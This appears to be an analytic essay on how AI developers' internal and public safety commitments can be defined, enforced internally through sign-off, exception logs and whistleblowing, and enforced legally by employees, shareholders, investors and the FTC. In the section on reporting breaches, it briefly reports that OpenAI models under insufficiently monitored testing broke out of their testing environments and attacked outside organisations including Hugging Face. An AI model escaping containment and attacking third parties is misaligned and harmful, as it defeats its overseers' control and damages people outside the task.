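The evidence for the assurance is mostly recollection. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly said he believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of this kind. His statement has since been taken down, but other people remember reading it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled discussing the subject with Dario Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, release only second-best ones, and wait for somebody else to move first.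 According to a second-hand account, Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another early investor, had the same impression.

The written record is thinner and vaguer. Anthropic wrote in a blog post that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities". It also disclosed that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. Amodei said in public that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models far bigger than other organisations' models. None of these statements contains the policy that Gwern remembered, though they are consistent with it.

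Some Anthropic employees, asked about it later, said there had never been an explicit commitment, only something like the company's working priorities at the time. Defenders of the company add that a wish is not even a statement of intent, since people often do things they wish they did not have to do. In their view, listeners who badly wanted one responsible developer to exist mistook a passing remark for a promise. They also think it unfair to attack a company over a few people's impressions of private conversations.

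That may be right about the published sentence, but it explains the private conversations less well. Moskovitz and Gwern are very different people, yet they reported much the same understanding. Others say they heard it from Anthropic staff over several years. The misunderstanding, if it was one, also helped the company with investors and recruits, which gave it a reason not to correct it. None of this shows that Amodei meant to mislead anyone. He may have described a plan he sincerely held in 2022 without expecting his listeners to treat it as permanent.

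Whether the release of Claude 3 Opus broke the assurance depends on which version of the assurance is correct. The release contradicts the policy that Gwern described, but not a promise to avoid building far bigger models than everyone else. Its effect on the overall pace of AI progress is almost impossible to measure. There is good evidence that many people believed Anthropic had such a rule, but not that Anthropic ever adopted one.

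### Base, measure, deadline and judge

These cases suggest that outsiders can check a commitment only if they know its base, measure, deadline and judge. The base is what the promise covers or takes a share of, such as the compute a company holds on a certain date or the rival models it promises not to overtake. The measure is the rule for deciding what counts, for example whether a chatbot's filter qualifies as safety research or a profit forecast qualifies as profit. The deadline is the date by which the company must act or, for a standing rule, how long the rule lasts. The judge is the person or body that decides whether the company kept its word.

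The company in the compute example could pass this test in two sentences. It could promise to devote at least 80,000 chip-years to controlling systems smarter than people by the end of June 2027, and publish a list of the kinds of project that qualify. It could also name an auditor to announce whether it had kept the promise. If the number of chips were commercially sensitive, the auditor could keep it confidential. The public would then have to trust the auditor for that number, but would know that someone outside the company had checked it.

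Standing promises about strategy are harder to write this way, because a company may have good reasons to change its mind. Anthropic could still have said that, until it announced otherwise, it would not release a model that beat every public rival on a named set of tests. Such a promise is easy to withdraw, but with it Moskovitz and Gwern would not have had to work out the policy from a conversation, and releasing such a model without first announcing a change would have been an obvious breach.

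A minor episode at OpenAI in 2024 shows how much it helps outsiders to know a promise's terms. The company had promised in its safety framework to maintain a public scorecard of its models' risk in each category it tracked. When it released GPT-4o that May, it wrote only that no category was above "medium", and it later added a single overall rating. Outside readers compared this with the framework and pointed out that the ratings for each category were missing. They could do this without leaks or interviews with former staff because the promise and the incomplete scorecard were both on OpenAI's website. OpenAI published the missing ratings in August.

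## How unpublished commitments are enforced inside a company

Outsiders could spot OpenAI's incomplete scorecard, but usually only a company's own staff can notice when it breaks an unpublished rule. The response then depends on the company's internal procedure. In a thorough procedure, someone writes the rule down, and managers name an owner who is responsible for applying it. The owner or a committee must sign off before a launch or a large training run. Whoever grants an exception records it. Staff report any breach they see, and someone who does not answer to the owner decides what to do.

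Much of the evidence about these steps comes from cases where one failed and someone talked to a journalist or testified in court. This probably makes internal enforcement look worse than it is, because successful enforcement, such as a committee delaying a launch by two weeks, is rarely reported.

### Writing the rule and naming an owner

A company might prohibit all internal use of a new model until it passes test X. The rule's author has to decide what score counts as a pass, whether a trial by five engineers counts as use, and whether the model needs another test after further training. If the text leaves these points open, the rule's owner will have to settle them later, probably in the week when a team wants to start using the model.

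The person responsible for an unpublished commitment needs enough authority to stop a team from breaking it. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics, many of them in companies' own responsible-AI teams. With little support from senior leaders, they had to persuade engineers and product managers to take ethical problems seriously. Companies set their goals around product launches and metrics, and ethical problems are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also deprived the ethics workers of the contacts and institutional knowledge they relied on.

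The sample was small, and people who do this work have an interest in saying it deserves more support. But the point about reorganisations seems especially serious for an unpublished rule. If the owner of test X moves to another department and the new manager has never heard of the rule, nobody can look it up in a public document, and it can lapse without anybody deciding to drop it. Anthropic reduces this risk by giving its Responsible Scaling Officer a formal title and written powers, so that a departure leaves an obvious vacancy.

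### Sign-off and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a formal joint board, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft could put OpenAI's models into its own products, so a rule covering only OpenAI's launches would have missed many users. According to OpenAI's update for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. It did not review decisions earlier in development, such as whether to train a model of a given size. GPT-4 was the first model whose deployment met the threshold.

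Microsoft had reportedly bypassed the board before then. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to the investigation, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge, against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance.

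Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had made a vaguer version of the allegation in June 2024, saying that some employees thought Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before it was properly tested. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article that introduced his group, and that Microsoft denied it. The New Yorker's account is stronger evidence because its reporters had documents as well as interviews. Even so, the board's rules do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a limited test on real users counted as a deployment, and a manager at Microsoft may have believed that it did not.

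If the account is right, the sign-off failed because Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine, so it could start the test without any action by the board. A sign-off is harder to skip if the launch cannot technically happen without it. A developer could, for example, set up its release software so that no model reaches users until two named people have entered their approval. A joint board needs this kind of control more than an internal committee does, because neither company can discipline the other's staff.

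Under OpenAI's safety framework, as described in Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023), an advisory group would review safety reports and send them to both the executives and the board. The executives would make the decisions, and the board could reverse them. Sending the reports straight to the directors is a sensible precaution, because otherwise they might hear of a problem only from the people whose decision they would have to reverse. But a board that learns of a risky launch a month late has a much harder choice than one that learns of it the day before, because withdrawing a model that customers already use is more disruptive than delaying it.

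### Exceptions

A company sometimes has good reasons to waive a rule, but waivers are risky when the person who wants the exception is also the one who tells colleagues it was granted. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described such a case in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

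Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a similar allegation at the trial. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, said that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo would prove the facts. Molo and Murati may have been describing the same launch, but their claims differ because a company's lawyers can agree to waive a review that is needed. Murati's account is stronger evidence because she testified under oath about a conversation she took part in, although she now runs another AI company.

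A written record could have settled the question in minutes. The company could treat an exception as valid only if the person who grants it signs a dated entry naming the model, the reason and an expiry date, and sends the safety board a copy before the launch. Under that rule, Murati would not have had to rely on Altman's word about what the lawyers had said. A log also reveals patterns. If eight of the last ten models needed an exception from the same test, either the test is unsuitable or the company has largely abandoned the rule.

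Executives in a hurry may skip both the test and the log entry, and then the log won't show that a test was missed. Someone therefore has to compare the log with a list of the models in use.

### Reporting a breach

When sign-off and the exception log both fail, the company depends on staff to speak up. Two OpenAI employees did so in 2026, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Business Standard. They emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked several organisations, including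 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The public knows about this exchange because the newspaper saw the messages and the employees spoke without permission. Better monitoring might not have stopped the attack, and the executives may not have broken any rule by refusing to add it. They could turn down the employees' advice by citing the schedule, but if a written standard had set a minimum level of monitoring, somebody would have had to approve an exception under their own name to go below it. A board that reviewed only launches would probably not have helped, since OpenAI was still testing the models.

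OpenAI published its existing formal policy for raising concerns in October 2024, after a public dispute over non-disclosure agreements that seemed to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* portrays the policy as general, with few specific protections or guarantees for employees who use it. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and those it dismisses may also lose large future payouts.

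Reports at OpenAI go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. An employee who sends a report has no way to know whose interests the lawyers will put first, though they may well handle it fairly.

Anthropic describes three channels for its staff: an emergency system for incidents of possible misuse of its services, a forum for general safety concerns and suggestions, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the rules for the anonymous channel in December 2025.

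AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how that version worked. Anthropic wrote it for employees and directors, but it also seemed to cover research partners and outside organisations that evaluate models. Reports filed through NAVEX, an outside platform, went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer. People could use the platform from a private device, even after leaving the company, and a random password let them return to answer questions anonymously.

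Anthropic said it considers raising such a concern internally to be legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI could not tell which law the company meant. Whistleblower statutes protect some reports regardless of company policy. Anthropic's policy did not cover other kinds of misconduct. The company promised to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, but AIWI found no details of what the company would measure.

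The main weakness is that the officer who approves launches also receives most reports of breaches. An employee who knows that the officer approved a doubtful launch can write to the president instead, but one who sees only that a team skipped a test may unknowingly report it to the officer who agreed to skip it. Anonymity is also limited in a small team. If only six engineers saw the test results, the officer could probably guess who wrote the report.

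### The campaign to publish reporting policies

When AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 for companies to publish these policies, OpenAI was the only large developer that had published a full one. A comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute that month found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published only parts of theirs. xAI had answered the institute's questions about its policy, and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, had disclosed nothing.

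AIWI's open call, *AI Companies*, grades companies on how much they disclose about their whistleblowing policies, not on how good those policies are. A company at Level 0 reveals little more than that it has a policy and a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including who may report, who investigates and how long investigators have. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, the number of retaliation complaints and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company. AIWI asked every company to reach at least Level 1.

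AIWI's best argument for publishing reporting policies comes from its interviews with current and former insiders, from which it concluded that many did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using the official channels. The participants were volunteers, so their answers don't show how common the problem is. But employees can read a public policy without anyone at work noticing, and a document that mostly contains procedures and deadlines is unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

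AIWI also cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and pays awards to whistleblowers. About three-quarters of those who received an award in 2021 had first tried to raise the problem internally. In 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, the victim had reported internally first. This is weaker evidence against internal channels than it seems, because an employer can retaliate only against someone it has identified, and a person who goes straight to a regulator may stay unknown. As evidence that internal reporting benefits companies, AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. The study found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, but companies that handle reports well may also be better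 managed in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

By AIWI's count of 18 December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of six major developers that had published a policy. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. None of the six had reached Level 2, though Anthropic had informally shared some information about the use of its channel during a review with METR. AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that another company had sent a cease-and-desist letter about the campaign, but he would not name the company.

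A company can publish its policy for reporting breaches while keeping the rules themselves internal. This would help an engineer who knows about a test the rules require and wants to report a breach, but not a new colleague who has never heard of the test.

### Turner's review body

Someone independent of the owner should decide what to do about a breach, but almost everyone in a company ultimately answers to its chief executive. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, accepted this limit in *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, his published design for Google. He proposed a seven-member Defense AI Review Body that would check contracts with military, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies against two standards but could not block them. One standard requires appropriate human control over each decision to use force. The other bars the use of bulk data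 to profile people unless specific facts have already made them subjects of an investigation.

The chief scientist would appoint the members. At least four would come from AI research and development, two from teams that work on defence or public-sector projects, and one from another field, such as the law of armed conflict. Members would be given at least a fifth of their working time for the role, and at least four full-time staff would support them. The public-sector members would have to step aside when the body reviewed their own teams' deals.

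For example, Google's cloud division might want to sell an intelligence agency a system that gives people risk scores based on location data from commercial brokers. The process could then go like this:

1. A member from AI research judges that the contract may break the profiling standard, so the body reviews it before anyone signs.
2. Once the body has all the documents, it has ten business days to reach a finding and can extend this by ten more. If it does nothing in that time, the contract may go ahead.
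3. Five of the seven members find that the contract breaks the standard, and the body tells the chief scientist within two business days.
4. The chief scientist has two more business days either to approve the contract anyway or to pass the finding to the chief executive. Nobody else may approve it.
5. The chief executive approves the contract and explains the decision in writing. A majority of the body still disagrees and records its reply.
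6. The yearly report to AI staff counts one override at the level of the chief executive, and notes that the body maintained its disagreement.

With a sixth vote, the body would also have sent its finding to a committee of the board, though five votes would have been enough for the standard on the use of force. The committee would not have had to act. Turner says he included some less important provisions, such as escalation to the board, so that he could give them up in negotiations.

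The yearly report would not include the body's written finding or the chief executive's explanation. An engineer assigned to the system could learn a little more by asking for its compliance status. The body would then have ten business days to tell the engineer that leadership had overridden a finding, which standard was involved, and whether the chief scientist or chief executive had made the decision. After that, the company could not require the engineer to keep working on the system as a condition of employment.

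Turner also tried to stop leaders from quietly getting rid of the body, as he believes Google did with its 2018 AI principles. Leaders would have to give all affected AI staff 30 days' notice before dissolving it, changing its mandate or cutting its budget below the initial level. A notice of dissolution would have to disclose any unresolved findings. Leaders could break this rule too, but staff who knew about it would see that no notice had come.

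The chief scientist's power over appointments is a weak point. Four of the first seven terms would end within two years, and the chief scientist could fill those seats with people who seldom object to a contract. The chief scientist could also remove a member early, with a written explanation that only the other members would receive. The yearly report might then show no overrides, and staff could take this to mean that every contract met the standards.

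Turner expects lawyers to protect the body's records as well. A company lawyer would attend its deliberations, which he thinks would make them privileged, so a plaintiff could not force the company to hand them over. Courts may not accept this for every document, because a lawyer's presence does not by itself turn a business discussion into legal advice. If they did, outsiders would lose one of the few ways they learn about overrides.

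### Why visibility to staff might be enough

A chief executive can ignore private advice with almost no consequences, because hardly anyone knows about it. Under Turner's design, the consequences would come later, when all the AI staff concerned read the same number in the yearly report. An engineer who hears a rumour about an override may say nothing, not knowing whether colleagues have heard it or would care. After the report, the engineer can ask about the override in a staff meeting, knowing that everyone else could have read about it. Researchers who are hard to replace can also threaten to leave, a threat that is more credible when many people share a grievance at the same time.

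Leaders may accept an internal report more readily than a public one, since customers and rivals would not receive it. But at a company as large as Google, so many people would read the report that one of them might well leak it. A careful chief executive would have to assume that the number in it could reach a newspaper, which gives an internal report some of the force of a public one.

Staff cannot judge how serious overrides are from their number alone. Three overrides could involve disputes over missing paperwork, or systems that choose targets faster than any person can check them. Staff who cannot tell these cases apart may overreact to the paperwork disputes or get used to overrides involving such systems.

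### When a rule enforces itself

A company keeps a self-enforcing commitment because breaking it would cost more than it gains, without any court. The idea comes from economists' work on informal agreements. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy analysed agreements that last because the parties value their future relationship more than the immediate gain from cheating. A simple version of their reasoning, with a chance of detection added, fits a company's promise to its staff. Leadership keeps the rule if

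G ≤ p · S · d / (1 − d)

Here G is what leadership gains from a breach, and p is the chance that staff detect it. S is the yearly loss after detection, as people leave or stop trusting their managers. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is how much a loss next year counts compared with the same loss today.

If the losses start next year and never end, their total value today is S·d + S·d² + S·d³ + … = S·d/(1 − d). Multiplying this by p gives the expected loss from a breach. As an invented example, let G = 100, S = 20 and d = 0.9. If staff are certain to detect the breach, the expected loss is 20 × 0.9/0.1 = 180. If the chance of detection is 0.6, the expected loss is 108, which is more than the gain, so the rule holds. If the chance is 0.3, the expected loss is 54, and leadership does better by breaking the rule.

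Publishing a commitment adds to the company's loss from breaking it, because customers, investors or legislators may also react. If this additional loss is 10 a year, the total yearly loss rises from 20 to 30. The table shows the expected loss from a breach that would gain the company 100.

| Chance that staff detect the breach | Rule known only to staff | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 108: the rule holds | 162: the rule holds |
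| 0.45 | 81: the rule fails | 121.5: the rule holds |
| 0.3 | 54: the rule fails | 81: the rule fails |

Publication changes the outcome only when the chance of detection is between about 0.37 and 0.56. Above that range, the staff's reaction is enough on its own to deter a breach. Below it, leadership expects to get away with a breach too often for the extra loss from publication to deter it. At a chance of 0.3, the outside loss would have to be a little over 17 a year, almost as large as the loss from staff, for the rule to hold. Publishing a rule therefore does little to enforce it if the company lets few people see the test records.

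The calculation assumes that publication doesn't change the chance of detection. Publication could raise it, since more engineers would know the rule and journalists would ask about it. An increase from 0.3 to 0.4 would bring the expected cost of breaking a published rule to 108, which is just enough. Publication could also lower the chance of detection if managers hid breaches more carefully because they would have more to lose from a scandal.

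Small changes in the discount factor, d, also matter. At a detection chance of 0.6, the unpublished rule holds when d is 0.9 but fails when d is 0.89, because the expected loss from a breach drops from 108 to about 97. At d = 0.8, the rule fails even if staff detect every breach. Leaders who expect to leave soon, or who fear that a rival will put them out of business, may care little about losses several years away. Delayed detection also weakens the rule. If staff learned about the breach a year later, from a yearly report, the losses would start a year later and the expected loss would again drop from 108 to about 97.

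The model leaves out the possibility that the loss from staff is temporary, since a company can hire replacements and people's anger fades. If the loss of 20 a year ended after five years, the expected loss at a detection chance of 0.6 would be about 44 instead of 108. With these numbers, the staff's reaction also cannot deter a breach worth more than 180, even if detection is certain, and leaders who think the next AI model will decide which company dominates the industry may value a breach at far more than that.

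A single probability also oversimplifies detection. Staff may know exactly what happened and still disagree about whether it broke the rule, as could easily happen with OpenAI's promise of 20% of compute. Those who are sure it broke the rule may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. Leadership also sometimes breaks a rule because the rule is bad, and staff may then welcome the breach.

The model also treats the staff as a single group that punishes leadership, but many employees own shares or options and profit from a successful launch. Some will think the rule was excessive or the chief executive made the right decision. If objectors cost the company 20 a year but colleagues who welcome the launch work hard enough to add 12, the net loss is 8 a year. With a 0.6 chance of detection, the expected cost is then only about 43.

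Staff can even punish the people who try to hold a leader to account. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Most employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was chief executive again within days.

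## Whether courts can enforce an unpublished commitment

American courts do not enforce a company's rules just because the company adopted them. A claimant must show that breaking the rule also violated their own legal rights, such as rights under a contract or an investor's protection against fraud. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations headquartered in San Francisco, so California law usually governs their employment contracts and Delaware law governs their directors' duties.

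### Employees

Employees can sometimes enforce a promise that nobody outside the company has read. The leading California case on how long such a promise lasts is the California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy "so long as there is no change that will materially affect" its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that it would drop the policy the following April to gain more flexibility. It later chose not to argue in court that a change had materially affected its business plan.

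Sixty former managers sued, but most had signed releases, which left eight with a contract claim. The court held, by four votes to three, that Pacific Bell could end the policy. Both sides accepted that a policy can become part of an employment contract when staff respond to it by staying in their jobs. The majority said that such a policy binds the employer while in force, but that the employer can end one of indefinite length if it has kept it for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits such as pensions. Pacific Bell had kept its policy for about six years and given more than five months' notice.

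Chief Justice George, dissenting, pointed out that Pacific Bell had assured its managers that the condition was not an "easy out" and meant a serious financial situation. He thought the majority had made an employer's promise "only as good as the employer's desire to keep the promise". His criticism seems too strong for the period before the notice expires. Suppose a developer promises its staff that it will take no military contracts, and the promise becomes part of their employment contracts. Under *Asmus* the company could withdraw the promise with fair warning, but it would breach those employment contracts if it secretly signed a military contract while the promise stood. The staff would have something like a right to advance notice of the change, which is much of what Turner wanted from his notice rule at Google.

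The wording affects how easily a company can withdraw. The majority treated Pacific Bell's policy as indefinite because it thought nobody could reasonably measure the condition in it. It accepted that a contract can also run until an ascertainable event, and cited one that was to last until the end of a war. A developer would therefore find it harder to drop a promise with a fixed end date than a promise to avoid military work "while business conditions allow". OpenAI gave its compute promise a four-year period, which would help a researcher who claimed that the promise was part of their contract.

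The researcher would also have to show that OpenAI had promised something to them personally. The California cases that *Asmus* built on concerned job security, severance pay and pensions, all of which benefit the employee. A rule against launching untested models mainly benefits the public. A promise that no engineer will have to work on weapons fits the precedents much better, because it concerns the engineer's own job.

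Even a researcher who won would probably receive money rather than the promised compute. Contract damages cover the claimant's own loss, which is hard to value when the researcher had too little compute for a year but was paid on time. Courts seldom order a company to carry out such a promise, partly because a judge would then have to supervise how the company allocates its compute.

An internal rule also gives employees little protection against dismissal. Many American companies employ people "at will", so either side can end the job at any time without giving a reason. In the California Supreme Court's *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide*, the dismissed employee conceded that an implied agreement requiring good cause for dismissal cannot override a clear, signed at-will clause. Knapp Petersen & Clarke's *California Supreme Court Bolsters At-Will Employment* (2001) describes a similar difficulty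 for staff whose handbook says they are employed at will. An engineer dismissed for insisting on test X would probably need the protection of a whistleblowing statute.

Some promises that never become contracts still have legal force. A court may compensate an employee who reasonably relied on a clear promise and lost something as a result. If the employer never meant to keep the promise, the employee may have a claim for fraud. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court let a man sue an employer for fraud because he alleged that it had persuaded him to move from New York to Los Angeles with assurances about job security that it knew to be false.

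A safety researcher could try the same argument if they had turned down a better-paid job because a developer said it would never release the most capable model on the market. The argument would fail if the recruiter had sincerely described a plan that the company later abandoned, which is one plausible reading of what Amodei told people in 2022. An internal memo showing that leaders had already scheduled such a release would help the researcher a great deal. But the researcher could not claim to have relied on a rule known only to three executives.

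### Shareholders and the duty of oversight

More AI developers have public shareholders than a year ago. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. OpenAI is still private. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it is expected to list in the first half of 2027.

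Anthropic's new public shareholders can sue, but they have little hope of changing its rules by voting. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors.

Shareholders can claim that a company's directors failed to oversee a critical risk. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder in the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sued its directors after contaminated ice cream killed three people. A lower court had dismissed the suit, and the Supreme Court revived it. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) explains that the court found no good-faith effort by the board to oversee food safety, based on allegations that included the lack of a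 board committee on it. The court had to take the shareholder's factual claims as true at that stage, so it did not decide whether the directors were liable.

Claims of this kind usually fail. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats a well-known description of them as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The shareholder must show bad faith, which *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019) explains as the directors knowing they were not doing their duty.

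Suppose a developer's board adopts an internal rule that it must see the results of a particular test before each launch. If the directors receive and read the results, the rule is good evidence that they took oversight seriously. But if the results stop arriving and nobody asks why, the rule helps a shareholder who sues, because it shows the directors knew what they were supposed to check. Having no rule is also risky. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019), the court reiterated that a board may fail in its duty by leaving compliance entirely to management.

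A developer's lawyers would reply that Delaware courts have mostly applied this duty to breaches of the law and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. Blue Bell had to obey food-safety regulations, but skipping an internal test is not illegal in itself. The shareholder would have a much stronger case if an AI-specific statute also required the test.

Anthropic's directors have a further duty because the company is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, says that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over this balance. In a listed company, those suing must own, alone or together,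 at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. A shareholder could not win merely by showing that the board had repealed a good safety rule, because the court would defer to any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement could have approved it.

Shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records before they sue. VanHofwegen describes in *Marchand v. Barnhill* how the Blue Bell shareholder used them. Management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the shareholder found no mention of them in the board's minutes.

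Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. A shareholder with a proper purpose can still normally see the board's minutes and the materials that directors received, but will have more trouble getting engineers' emails and working documents. An internal rule would therefore probably be available if the board adopted it by resolution, but not if it was a team standard that never reached the directors. The shareholder also needs a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing, which is hard to find if neither the rule nor the breach has become known. The company can also demand confidentiality, which may prevent a shareholder who reads the rule from telling anyone else about it.

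### Investors who were misled

Securities law protects investors from deception, so most claims are based on something the company said. The law's limits are clearest in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a type with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 an international body decided to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, and its share price fell by 41%. An investor sued, arguing that SEC rules had required the company to disclose the risk.

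The court held unanimously that breaking a disclosure rule is not enough to support a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b), a central anti-fraud rule. The rule forbids false statements and half-truths, which are accurate as far as they go but leave out a critical qualification. It does not cover pure omissions, when a company says nothing on the subject and the circumstances give its silence no special meaning. The SEC can still take action against a company that withholds information the SEC's rules require it to disclose.

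Suppose a developer has an unpublished rule that every model must pass test X before launch, but its chief executive has waived it for the last three models.

| What the company has told investors | How a court would probably see it |
|---|---|
| Nothing about testing | A pure omission, so no claim under Rule 10b-5(b) |
| "Every model passes test X before launch" | A false statement |
| "Our policy requires every model to pass test X" | A half-truth, because it leaves out the waivers |

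The company would be safest if it had never mentioned the test. Publishing the rule would create the risk of a lawsuit, although following the rule or disclosing the waivers would remove most of that risk.

Anthropic has made public statements that investors could compare with its internal rules. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident of their safety, and said the company would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If an internal schedule turned out to put launch dates ahead of unfinished safety tests, an investor could argue that he had misled the market.

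Anthropic's lawyers would point to the prospectus, which was much more cautious. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that it warns that release decisions involve judgement calls and that the company cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. This does not directly contradict Amodei, since a company can take its time over its own models without trying to slow the industry, but a court might find his promise too vague for investors to rely on. Federal law also protects many statements about the future, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering. Lawyers could argue over whether that exception covers a message on the first day of trading.

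A general risk warning does not always protect a company that already knows of a more serious problem. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim over a privacy flaw in Google+, the company's social network. They alleged that executives had received an internal memo about the consequences of disclosing the flaw, and that Alphabet then told investors its risks had not materially changed. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Investors suing an AI developer could similarly use a log of waived safety tests as evidence of what the company knew.

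Investors must also show that the deception caused their loss. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* says that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price in premarket trading on the day Axios reported warnings by staff at Anthropic and OpenAI about unreleased models. The timing does not show that the warnings caused the fall.

The law is stricter about the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a company can be liable for leaving out facts it should have stated there, and investors need not prove that it meant to deceive them. If Anthropic lost such a case and its shares were worth $60 when investors sued, damages could reach $23 for each share sold at $83. But no general rule requires a company to list all its internal policies, so an investor would have to show that the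 missing fact was both required and important. Someone who bought on the open market would also have to trace their shares to the offering, which may be difficult because existing holders could sell some of theirs early.

### Consumers and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a company deceives consumers if its statements, omissions or practices are likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that affects their choices. An omission usually counts as deceptive because it makes something else the company conveyed misleading. Breaking an entirely private rule therefore usually doesn't deceive consumers.

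If a chatbot company breaks an internal rule to delete conversations after 30 days, the FTC could not base a deception case on that rule alone. But if the company's website promises deletion after 30 days, an internal rule telling engineers to keep copies for a year becomes evidence of deception. The FTC's 2020 case against the video-call company Zoom followed this pattern. Zoom had told users that it offered end-to-end encryption, which would prevent even Zoom from reading their calls. The FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could give it access.

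Zoom settled by agreeing to an order that required a security programme, and paid no fine. Such an order can turn a company's loose promise into an enforceable duty. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier FTC order on privacy.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if the company has said nothing about them. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. An internal safety rule could help the FTC's case as evidence that managers knew about the harm and had a practical way to reduce it, but the FTC would be enforcing the law against unfairness, not the rule itself.

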